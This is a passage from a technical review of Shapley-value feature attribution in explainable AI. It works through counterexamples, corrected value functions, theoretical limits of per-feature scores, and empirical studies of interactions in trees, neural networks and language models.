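A possible objection is that yes-or-no functions are a special case. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, respond with classifiers that have more than two classes or features with more than two values. For regression, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a tree with only two features. It outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$. The average output is 3/4, and the contributions at (1, 1) are:

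| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ enters first | +1/4 | 0 |
| $x_2$ enters first | −1/4 | +1/2 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1/4 |

The first feature determines the output on its own but scores 0. The second has no effect once $x_1$ is 1, yet its score is the entire difference between the output and the average output.

Both causes contribute here too. The second feature has a main effect of 1/2 because the average includes inputs with $x_1 = 0$, where that feature affects the output. An interaction of −1/2 removes this effect when $x_1 = 1$, but the equal split assigns half of the interaction to $x_1$. That half happens to cancel the main effect of $x_1$, which is 1/4, so $x_1$ scores 0. In a three-feature tree from the same overview, the only relevant feature also scores 0, while the two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5.

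### Replies

The dummy axiom guarantees a Shapley score of 0 only for a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero. Huang and Marques-Silva note that researchers had promised this score for features without influence on the prediction. Irrelevance is a weaker condition than being a dummy, because it concerns only whether the feature helps to guarantee one particular prediction. In the four-feature model, $x_4$ is irrelevant at (1, 1, 1, 1) but is not a dummy, since three of the four contributions in its row are positive.

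A positive score for $x_4$ is reasonable as a share of the difference from the average output, even though the final output is 0, because knowing that $x_4 = 1$ raises the average from 3/16 to 3/8. Huang and Marques-Silva warn that a reader might take the positive score to mean that $x_4$ could help to change the prediction. That reading would be wrong, and ranking the scores in a list makes it more likely.

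Relevance is an imperfect standard too, because the switch counts as relevant at (1, 1, 1), where flipping it alone does nothing and 0 is a defensible score. The definition also doesn't distinguish a feature that appears in only one abductive explanation from one that appears in all of them.

*A Refutation* says that NeurIPS rejected it in 2023 and recommends reading the public reviews. Its examples hold up when recalculated, but they refute only the use of Shapley values to identify which features guarantee a prediction, not their use for explainability in general. The admissions model and the two-feature tree are stronger evidence of a practical problem, because in both a feature scores 0 even though changing that feature alone changes the outcome.

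### Corrected value functions

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva propose listing all abductive explanations and scoring features by how often they appear, giving smaller explanations more weight. Irrelevant features appear in none of these explanations, so they score 0. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) cites several other scores built from abductive explanations.

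Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley value and blame only the value function. They first replace the model's output with a similarity test. The test gives 1 if an input has the same predicted class as the input being explained, or if its numerical output is within a tolerance $\delta$ of that input's output, and 0 otherwise. Averaging this test instead of the raw output corrects the scores for the two-feature tree. With $\delta = 0$, $v$ is 1/2 when neither feature or only $x_2$ is known, and 1 whenever $x_1$ is known, so $x_1$ scores 1/2 and $x_2$ scores 0.

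For yes-or-no models, the test either reproduces the output or reverses it. The scores keep their sizes, and $x_4$ still comes first in the four-feature model. A full repair needs a stricter value function, where $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes this function as giving importance to a feature when fixing it makes a set of fixed features sufficient for the prediction.

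Adding a feature can't undo a guarantee, so this $v$ never falls and no marginal contribution is negative. That rules out cancellation. A relevant feature completes at least one sufficient set and gets a positive score, while an irrelevant feature never does and scores 0. The examples change as follows:

| Model and input | Usual scores | Scores with the stricter $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| admissions, (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
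| switch, (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0.375, 0.125 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| two-feature tree, (1, 1) | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| four-feature model, (1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |

These scores always sum to 1, so they are no longer in the model's output units and don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Requiring a guarantee is also a strict test for real data, because a set of features that determines the prediction for all but one of a million possible inputs counts the same as a set that determines nothing, even if the exception could never occur in practice.

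For a certain class of Boolean circuits, exact Shapley values with the usual $v$ are fast to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is 0 for irrelevant features and non-zero for all others would reveal whether a feature is relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore argued in 2023 that no such score could be computed quickly for these circuits unless P = NP. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presents the corrected scores under the name nuSHAP.

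The stricter value function still produces one score per feature, so it must split interactions between features. At (1, 1), for example, each feature still scores 1/2 under both AND and OR.

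## What has been proved about the limits of per-feature scores

With $d$ features, a value function has $2^d - 1$ pure interaction terms, counting each feature's main effect as one. An additive attribution has only $d$ scores. If a method computes its scores linearly from $v$, as the Shapley value does, then by linear algebra the value functions that give every feature a score of zero form a space of at least $2^d - 1 - d$ dimensions. Adding any of these functions to $v$ leaves the scores unchanged. The space has at least 1 dimension for two features, 4 for three and 1,013 for ten.

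For the Shapley value, these numbers are exact. *Games with Identical Shapley Values* (Béal, Manea and colleagues, 2018) credits this result to *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (Kleinberg and Weiss, 1985). One set of building blocks for the hidden space has a value function for each group of two or more features, which is 1 when exactly one member of the group is present and 0 otherwise. The members are interchangeable and the value is 0 when all features are present, so each member scores 0. There are $2^d - 1 - d$ such groups, and any two value functions with the same Shapley values differ by a weighted sum of these building blocks.

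Two features have a single block, which adds 1 to the output when exactly one feature is present and leaves both scores unchanged. Adding the block to AND gives OR, and adding half of it gives the average of the two features, so all three models have the same scores. Adding the block 1,000 times wouldn't change the scores either, so equal scores put no limit on how much two models can differ when only one feature is present.

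The count applies to any $d$ numbers that depend linearly on $v$, including scores from single-feature removal, so it isn't an argument against the Shapley value in particular. It also doesn't measure how far trained models move in the hidden directions. If a model is known to have no interactions, $d$ scores determine all of $v$.

### The Shapley value as a projection

Béal and colleagues split any value function into an additive one with the same Shapley values and a remainder from the hidden space. For features A and B from the earlier sections, the split is:

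| Features present | $v$ | additive part | hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| both | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The Shapley value is a projection onto additive games in the sense that it replaces the value function $v$ with an additive one, and leaves $v$ unchanged if it is already additive.

In *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, Stern and Tettenhorst (2017) define a more detailed projection for each feature separately. They treat the sets of features as corners of a cube, where each edge adds one feature to a set. To isolate feature A, they label every edge that adds A with A's marginal contribution and every other edge with 0. They then look for a value function $v_A$ whose changes along the edges match these labels.

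An exact match is usually impossible. The changes in a value function must add up to the same total along every route from the empty set to the full set, but here the route that starts with A gives 2 + 0 and the route that starts with B gives 0 + 6. Stern and Tettenhorst therefore choose the $v_A$ with the smallest sum of squared mismatches, and they prove that its value with all features present is A's Shapley value. In this example $v_A$ is 3 with A alone, −1 with B alone and 4 with both:

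| Edge | target | change in $v_A$ | mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| add A to nothing | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| add A to B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| add B to nothing | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| add B to A | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last column is A's Shapley residual, as Kumar and colleagues define it. Strictly, it is the distance to the nearest value function, additive or not, and $v_A$ isn't additive, since 3 − 1 is not 4. But the residual is zero for every feature only if $v$ is additive. With two features, the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is half the size of the interaction term, so here it is 2.

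Kumar and colleagues computed residuals for a small decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. The average prediction is 0.24. For a reading with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the prediction is 0.40 when only the light level is known, 0.25 when only the hour is known, and 0.01 when both are known. Light therefore contributes +0.16 if it enters first and −0.24 if it enters second, so its score is −0.04. The interaction term is −0.40 and the residual has a length of 0.20, which indicates that the small score is an average of two larger effects. Exact residuals require every value of $v$, and Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features.

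A zero residual for feature $i$ proves that $i$ adds the same amount to every set, so all of its interaction terms are zero at this input. For a group $G$, one adds up the residuals of its members. A sum of zero proves that

$$v(C) = v(C \cap G) + v(C \setminus G)$$

for every set $C$. The members of $G$ may then interact with each other but not with anything outside, as with $x_2$ and $x_3$ in $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. Kumar and colleagues state this condition only for sets $C$ that contain the whole group, which is too weak. For $x_1x_2(1 - x_3)$ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the group of $x_2$ and $x_3$ meets the weaker condition even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact when $x_3$ is absent.

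These results concern $v$, and a zero residual at one input does not imply that the model has no interactions. If a model is the sum of one function of the features in $G$ and another function of the rest, the group's residual is zero under the interventional value function. But the residual can also be zero at an input when the model is not such a sum. For example, in $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with features that average zero, every residual is zero at $(1, 1, 0)$, because the product contributes zero to $v$ whichever of its features are known. Raising $x_3$ from there would still add an amount that depends on $x_2$.

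Under the conditional value function, correlation alone can produce a residual. In the earlier example of $x_1 + 3x_2$, where the features have correlation $\alpha$, both residuals at (1, 1) have length $2|\alpha|$.

### Insertion error

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the loss in the units of the model's output. They insert a set of features $S$ into an all-zero baseline and compare the change in output with the sum of the scores $\alpha_i$ for those features. The insertion error is

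$$\Big|\, v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big|$$

and the total insertion error is the sum over all subsets $S$.

For AND with scores $a$ and $b$, the three non-empty subsets have errors of $|a|$, $|b|$ and $|1 - a - b|$. The sizes of several numbers always add up to at least the size of their sum, and

$$a + b + (1 - a - b) = 1$$

so no pair of scores can have a total error below 1. The Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 reach this minimum, but so do 1 and 0, and so do 0 and 0. The same argument works for any two features, where the minimum is the size of the interaction term. For A and B it is 4.

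You et al. prove a lower bound on the total error of per-feature scores, summed over all subsets of features, for sums of two overlapping products. The features are divided into three equal blocks, and the function adds the product of all features in the first two blocks to the product of all features in the last two. The smallest case is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1). With scores $a$, $b$ and $c$, the errors for $\{2\}$, for $\{1, 3\}$ and for all three features are $|b|$, $|a + c|$ and $|2 - a - b - c|$. The expressions inside the absolute values add to 2 for any scores, so these three errors sum to at least 2. Scores of 0, 1 and 0 reach this minimum, with errors that total exactly 2 over all subsets.

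You et al. prove the general case by assigning each subset of features a weight between −1 and 1 so that the scores cancel. The weighted sum of the outputs is then a lower bound on the total error. The theorem gives no formula for how the bound depends on the number of features, $d$. They computed the bound with a linear-programming solver for 2 to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve to the results, and conjectured that the exponential growth continues.

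The minimum total error over all subsets can grow with the number of features just because there are more subsets. Setting every score to 0 gives these models a total error of $2^{d/3+1}$, so the minimum is at most that. With 18 features this is 128 over 262,144 subsets, an average of about 0.0005. The average is so small because very few subsets contain every feature in either product.

### One product: insertion against deletion

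A single product of $d$ features looks even easier by this measure. You et al. point out that when all features equal 1, scores of zero have a total insertion error of 1 for any $d$, because the output is nonzero only when every feature is included.

But scores of zero leave the whole prediction unexplained, so a complete attribution, whose scores must sum to 1, can't use them. When the features are split into two nonempty sets, the scores across both sets still sum to 1, but neither set produces any output alone, so their two errors add up to at least 1. There are $2^{d-1} - 1$ such splits, so every complete attribution has a total insertion error of at least that much. For ten features this is 511, against 1 for scores of zero. With two features, a complete attribution can match the total error of zero scores, which is why the AND example doesn't reveal the difference.

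The deletion error starts from the full input instead. It compares the fall in output when the features in $S$ go to zero with the sum of their scores:

$$\Big|\, v(N) - v(N \setminus S) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big|$$

Deleting any part of a product removes all of the output, so the scores within every non-empty subset of features would have to sum to 1. This is impossible with two or more features. Here too, You et al. use a linear program to prove a lower bound, fit an exponential curve for 2 to 20 features, and leave exponential growth as a conjecture.

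In this case a short calculation settles the question. The total error is convex in the scores and treats all features alike, so some set of equal scores must be among the best. The best common score is $1/k$ with $k$ close to $d/2$, and the minimum total error is

$$\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The total error is 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty. It grows almost as fast as $2^d$, so the conjecture is right about exponential growth in this case. The average error per subset doesn't grow exponentially. It is about 0.25 with ten features and 0.18 with twenty, which is substantial for an output of 1, unlike the average for inserted features with scores of zero.

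### Scores for groups

The errors disappear if groups of features can have their own scores. In an insertion test, a group's score counts only when all of its members are present. In a deletion test, it counts as soon as one member is missing. You et al. prove that if a polynomial's terms involve $m$ different groups of features, at most $m$ scores are needed for zero insertion and deletion error. For $2a + 3b + 4ab$ at (1, 1), the scores are 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for the pair. Deleting A removes 2 + 4 = 6, which matches the polynomial's fall from 9 to 3.

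The theorem is close to a restatement of the fact that the pure interaction terms add up to $v$. The practical difficulty is the number of groups, since one product needs only one group but a model with every possible interaction needs $2^d - 1$. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right groups.

The theorems of You et al. don't support their conclusion that networks built from per-feature contributions are "fundamentally incapable of modeling high-dimensional data". Their definition of these networks lets the weight on each feature depend on the entire input, so such a network could output a product exactly by putting the whole product into one weight. The bounds apply to a fixed list of scores for one input as its features are removed or restored. They also call the multiplied features correlated, but the theorems involve no data distribution, and the features interact in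 the sense used in this report.

Their own system learns its groups with an attention module, which selects groups that each contain 20% of an input's features. An existing network makes a prediction from each group, and the system adds up the weighted predictions. On ImageNet-S, an image dataset, its error rate was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original network and 30.6% for a version that used only the top 20% of patches by SHAP score. On MultiRC, a reading task, its error rate was 36.6%, compared with 31.8% for the original network. Learned groups had lower error than the single SHAP-selected group on both tasks, but their error was still well above the zero that ideal groups would have on a polynomial.

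### Behaviour near the input

People often want to know what a small change in one feature would do, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large class of attribution methods can fail completely at this task. Methods in this class are complete, with the average output over the baseline distribution, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, as the reference value. They are also linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get in a model consisting of its own function alone. The usual definition of linearity also restricts the scores of models with interactions. Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, but conditional Shapley values generally aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated.

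Suppose someone uses the scores at $x$ to decide between two possible behaviours of the output, such as rising or falling, as feature $j$ moves up to $\delta$ from its actual value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule that turns the scores into a decision, the lowest true-positive rate over all models in a class is never above the highest false-positive rate. By this worst-case measure, no rule does better than a coin flip that ignores the scores.

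The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the baseline must put some probability outside the interval around $x_j$. Second, the model class must include models that follow either of the two local behaviours inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

One feature is enough to see how the proof works. Take an input of 2 and a fixed baseline of 0:

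| Model | output at 0 | output at 2 | slope at 2 | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,\, x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| $\min(x,\, 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $x - 1$ | −1 | 1 | +1 | 2 |

The first two models have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small increase. The first and third are identical near the input but have different scores. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, and a model can vary between the input and the baseline to give this difference any value. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same construction in many dimensions, with models that depend only on feature $j$.

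The failure in the theorem comes from comparing the input with a distant baseline, not from interactions. A model without interactions would still have the problem, and giving scores to pairs of features wouldn't solve it. AND and OR, by contrast, have the same scores because of how the Shapley value divides an interaction.

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with the plain gradient. For any one differentiable model, the gradient shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on the model, and the gradient can fail for larger changes.

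### Worst cases and ordinary models

A worst-case theorem can depend on models that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They prove that if the baseline average of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with probability between 1/4 and 1/2. For $n = 2$, a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75 gives a slope of $2a - 1$ and a score of $a/4 - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

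The proposition as printed lacks a condition on the average of $X$ itself. A fixed baseline of 0.8 has a mean square of 0.64, within the stated range, but the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The range holds when the baseline averages zero. The score behaves more like a local slope when the baseline is close to the input, so even in this small family the failure rate depends heavily on the baseline.

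Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables about wine, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone, and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset and took 20 test examples for each. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

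The experiments tested the scores on two tasks. The first, called recourse, was to predict from the scores whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output. The second was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Three local methods, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

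This is evidence that the failure isn't confined to specially built models, but the recourse test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because it treats a high score as a sign that raising the feature would help. In a linear model with independent features, the score is $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, so a feature that would increase the output if raised still has a negative score when it is below its average. If the feature is distributed symmetrically around its average, half of its scores are positive whatever the sign of $\beta_i$, and the test does no better than chance. Someone who also knew $x_i$ and its average could recover $\beta_i$ exactly by dividing the score by the difference between them.

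The near-random results for recourse therefore show only that this way of reading the scores failed; the scores may still have contained information about direction. Bilodeau and colleagues chose this reading because others use scores this way in practice. The same problem may help explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average values than with one that set every feature to its minimum. With the minimum as the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is never negative, so in a linear model the score has the same sign as the coefficient. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every rule, including rules that take the input into account.

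The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues can guarantee is to run the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ times the change in the feature. To detect a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, a test with $n$ random evaluations never raises a false alarm, and succeeds with probability at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

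For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations of one feature give a success rate of 92%. When several features can change together, the number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 evaluations for a success rate above 90%.

The theorem does not apply to simpler model classes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that SHAP scores are informative for decision trees of limited depth with outputs between −1 and 1, when the data have a positive density everywhere. An explanation counts as informative here if it narrows down the possible models more than the prediction alone does, as measured by how well the remaining models can fit random labels on $n$ data points. The result holds for every such tree and every input once $n$ is large enough.

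The proof relies on completeness, which means that the prediction minus the sum of the scores equals the tree's average output. Trees that match this average can't fit some labellings that other trees of the same depth can. Because the proof uses only this average over all inputs, it doesn't guarantee that the scores show which way the output would move if one feature changed, or which features the tree combines.

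## What has been measured on trained models

How much additive scores hide depends on what a model has learned, so researchers have to measure it on fitted models. Kumar and colleagues' office-occupancy tree has a depth of three, which makes it small enough to check completely. They trained it on three quarters of 20,560 sensor readings. On the rest, its AUC was 0.991, meaning it ranked a random occupied reading above a random empty one about 99% of the time.

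For the reading in the previous section, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the contributions of the two features are:

| | light | hour |
|---|---|---|
| enters first | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| enters second | −0.24 | −0.39 |
| Shapley value | −0.04 | −0.19 |

The scores sum to −0.23, which takes the average prediction of 0.24 down to 0.01. (The paper's text gives 0.25 as the prediction for such readings, but only the 0.01 in its diagram fits this sum.) Replacing the light level with values from other readings would raise the prediction by 0.24 on average, yet someone who read only the scores would conclude that light barely matters here.

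When the hour varies and light stays at 320, the tree gives a mixture of high and low probabilities that averages 0.40. Most other light levels don't produce such a mixture, so the cancellation occurs mostly in one band of light readings. The tree could be inspected directly, which leaves no doubt that it contains the interaction. The experiment doesn't show how common such bands are in other models.

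### Data with a known interaction

Another way to be sure of the interaction is to generate the data. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* used 10,000 generated rows for its XOR experiment. The classifier reached perfect accuracy on validation data, while XGBoost models with only one of the features did no better than a constant guess. XGBoost's built-in importance still gave all the credit to one feature, which could be either of the two.

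SHAP gave each feature a score of 3.19. If these scores are in log-odds, the usual scale for XGBoost classifiers, their sum corresponds to a probability of about 0.998 for the correct class.

In 2020 this counted as a success for SHAP, because the other measures had missed one feature or both. Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, fitted random forests to XOR and four other known functions. SHAP again spread the credit for XOR over the individual features, but Oh treats this as a failure because neither feature has an effect alone. In both papers, SHAP's scores for XOR show that both features matter, but not that they matter only together.

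Oh proposes a different method that reports main effects and interactions separately, but the evidence for it is weak. The method computes a main effect as the change in output when one feature is shuffled, which is a removal effect. For XOR, this change should be 0.5 or −0.5 at every input, but Oh reports main effects below 0.01.

The 2020 paper also used per-feature scores to find an interaction that a model had failed to learn. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4x_5$ plus noise, where $x_3$ averages zero and $x_4$ and $x_5$ are fair coin flips coded as 0 and 1. A linear regression can capture only the average effect of $x_3$ in the product, which is 1.25 per unit, and nothing from $x_4$ or $x_5$. The researchers computed Shapley values for how strongly the features were related to the true outcomes and to the regression's predictions. Compared with the values for the true outcomes, those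 for the predictions were too high for $x_3$ and too low for $x_4$ and $x_5$. After the researchers added the product to the regression, the two sets of values no longer differed significantly.

### One curve per feature

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) tested additive explanations of whole neural networks. These explanations have one curve per feature, so a given value of a feature always contributes the same amount. They are stricter than explanations of single predictions, in which a feature's score can change with the values of the other features.

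One of their networks learned a known function from 50,000 generated samples. The function included $x_1x_2$ and $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, with all features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The product was not visible in the curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$, because it averages zero at any fixed value of either feature. The other interaction adds an average of $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ to the curve for $x_4$, which produced a peak at zero that looks like an effect of $x_4$ alone.

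Tan and colleagues also trained a network on a function without interactions. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.14, compared with 0.02 for an additive model fitted directly to the data. An additive model trained to imitate the network had an error of 0.12, slightly lower than the network's. They explain that a network combines all features in every layer and so introduces interactions that aren't in the original function. Some of what an additive explanation leaves out may therefore be the model's mistakes.

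They then explained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each, trained on five real datasets whose true interactions nobody knows. For RMSE lower is better, and for AUC (here out of 100) higher is better:

| Dataset | Measure | One curve per feature | Curves plus pairs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare (bicycle rentals) | RMSE | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Loan (loan risk) | RMSE | 2.35 | 2.13 | 1.91 |
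| Magic (a standard classification task) | AUC | 90.75 | 90.75 | 94.06 |
| Pneumonia (patient risk) | AUC | 82.24 | 82.23 | 82.18 |
| FICO (credit risk) | AUC | 79.42 | 79.44 | 79.37 |

On Bikeshare, the additive curves had more than twice the network's error, and adding pairwise interactions between features removed most of the difference. On Pneumonia and FICO, the curves were as accurate as the network. Adding pairwise interactions didn't help on Magic, but a decision tree imitating the network reached 91.44, so interactions among larger groups of features may matter there.

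These figures measure the explanations against the true outcomes, not the network's outputs. Equal accuracy on FICO shows that credit risk can be predicted this well without the network's interactions, but the network may still have some, since two equally accurate models can disagree about individual applicants.

Tan and colleagues also built curves by averaging SHAP scores over cases with the same feature value. On Bikeshare, these curves had an error of 1.02, while adding up each case's own SHAP scores gave an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's. Completeness guarantees this match, so checking that the scores add up can't reveal a large interaction. The extra error appears only when someone applies a score from one case to another.

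### Accurate models that disagree

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) tested, on 24 datasets for yes-or-no classification, whether models that make the same prediction also rank the features alike. The five models were logistic regression and four kinds of tree ensemble, each trained with three random seeds. The study kept the test cases that all five models put in the same class, 68.3% on average, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in 93,510 pairings by rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

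| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| all pairs in the main study | 0.572 | 35.4% |
| tree ensemble and logistic regression | 0.415 | 55.6% |
| XGBoost and logistic regression, identical training data | 0.369 | 61.9% |
| two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |

The last two rows come from a separate comparison of linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks.

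In 76.8% of all pairings, the models' three highest-ranked features differed in at least one place. On census data about income, XGBoost and logistic regression had different top threes for 99.5% of 200 people whom they classified alike. The top three were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. The result of an audit for sex discrimination could therefore depend on which of the two models was audited.

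Thackshanaramana B attributes the gap between trees and linear models to interactions, because only a tree's scores can include a share of an interaction. The paper presents a theorem that the gap stays above zero if the true function contains an interaction, however much data the models are trained on, and also claims that the gap disappears if the function has none.

That last claim is wrong, because a curved effect of one feature can produce a gap by itself. One example is $x_1^2 + x_2$, where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A good tree ensemble learns this function, but the best linear approximation is $1 + x_2$. At (2, 1), both outputs are above their average of 1. The attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 3 and 1 for the ensemble, but 0 and 1 for the linear model, so the ranking reverses even though the features don't interact.

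The evidence from the datasets has similar problems. Two models disagreed in 12.3% of pairings on a dataset of banknotes and in 61.4% on CNAE-9, a text dataset, and the paper attributes the difference to denser interactions in the text. But the banknote data have 4 features and CNAE-9 has 856. With so many features, the rank correlation depends heavily on the order of features whose scores are close to zero. More features also don't reliably mean more important interactions. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, additive curves lost least on Pneumonia and FICO, the two datasets with the most features.

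The study also used different scoring methods for different models, TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and these can use different value functions when features are correlated. On five datasets, it repeated the comparison with LIME, which fits a linear model to predictions for random variations of the input. The difference in mean correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. The paper attributes the smaller difference to LIME's linear approximations, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from the value functions.

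To show that chance in training wasn't responsible, the study also compared XGBoost models trained on identical data with different random seeds. Their rankings matched exactly on all 20 datasets. But with default settings, XGBoost uses every row and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed normally produces the same model. So the comparison can't show how much scores vary between different but equally good models.

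The study also counts two models as agreeing if they predict the same class, even if one assigns that class a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95. It shows convincingly that the choice of model affects which features rank highest, but not how much of the disagreement comes from interactions. Boosted trees with only one split each would be a better test, because they can learn curved effects but no interactions on the log-odds scale. If their top features matched those of logistic regression much more often than the top features of ordinary boosted trees do, interactions would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

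### Language models

In a language model, the features are usually tokens, which are words or parts of words. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between pairs of tokens in two models. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the preceding text, while BERT predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. The sentences came from Wikipedia, cut to at most 50 tokens. To remove a token, the researchers replaced it with a filler token, and for each pair $a$ and $b$ they computed

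$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{a\}) - v(N \setminus \{b\}) + v(N \setminus \{a, b\})$$

Here $v$ is the model's list of probabilities for all possible tokens. The length of the resulting vector was divided by the length of $v(N)$. The expression adds up the pure interaction terms of every group that contains both tokens, so it can also include their interactions with other tokens in the sentence.

Nobody knows the true interactions in these models, but linguistics offers something to compare the results with. Singhvi and colleagues found that:

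- interactions weakened as the two tokens were further apart, and as they were further from the token the model was predicting
- among pairs at the same distance, tokens with a closer grammatical connection tended to interact more, especially in BERT
- tokens within an idiom such as "break a leg" interacted more than average, consistently in BERT but in GPT-2 mainly at longer distances

The idiom result makes sense, because the meaning of "break a leg" isn't the sum of the meanings of its words. The effect of distance suggests that both models treat distant context more like a collection of separate words, so additive scores should lose less information there.

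The numbers are an imperfect measure of how large the interactions are, because the researchers converted the models' raw outputs to probabilities before comparing them. This conversion is itself non-additive, so even if two tokens had purely additive effects on the raw outputs, their effects on the probabilities would generally interact.

More recent studies directly test how well an explanation can reproduce a model's output when parts of the input are missing. *SPEX* (2025) reports that, on three datasets, explanations that include interactions reconstructed language-model outputs about 20% more faithfully than other methods. This figure is relative to those methods, so it does not measure the share of the output that additive scores miss.

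In the paper's example, a sentence contains the words "never" and "fails", and methods without interactions give both words positive scores for sentiment. This can happen if, for example, the sentiment is 0 with neither word, −1 with either alone and +1 with both. The interaction is then 3, and each word's score is its effect alone plus half the interaction, or −1 + 3/2 = 0.5, even though each word alone makes the sentence more negative.

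*ProxySPEX* (2025) compared an additive explanation with explanations that include interactions, using four datasets with hundreds of features each. The additive explanation was fitted by LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops unhelpful features. Its faithfulness levelled off below that of the others, which the paper attributes to the limits of the additive form. The paper also found that the interactions were often hierarchical, meaning that when a large group of features interacted, smaller groups within it usually did too.

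Additive scores have a more basic problem with models that compare images with text, because a single score for an image patch can't show which word the patch matches. CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so interactions between image and text are part of its design. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) tested on 500 inputs whether explanations could tell apart several objects in one image. Methods that also scored pairs of features passed, while methods with only one score per feature failed, including Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but average marginal contributions with different weights.

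### Where the loss is large

The Bikeshare network is the clearest real case of a large loss. Adding feature pairs closed about 74% of the gap in squared error between the additive curves and the network, compared with 53% on Loan. One likely reason is commuting, since the hour's effect on bicycle rentals depends on whether it is a working day. Language models are likely to have similar dependencies among nearby words, especially in idioms and negations, and CLIP has them between image and text.

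The loss is small where the features' separate effects already predict as well as the full model. On Pneumonia and FICO, replacing the network with additive curves would not measurably reduce accuracy. But the office tree shows that a low average loss doesn't guarantee a low loss for every input, because a model can be nearly additive for most inputs and still have a range where large effects cancel.

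The size of the loss remains uncertain for the largest language models. GPT-2 and BERT are much smaller than current systems, and the faithfulness comparisons depend on the dataset and how the researchers remove parts of the input.

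## What interaction scores recover and what they split again

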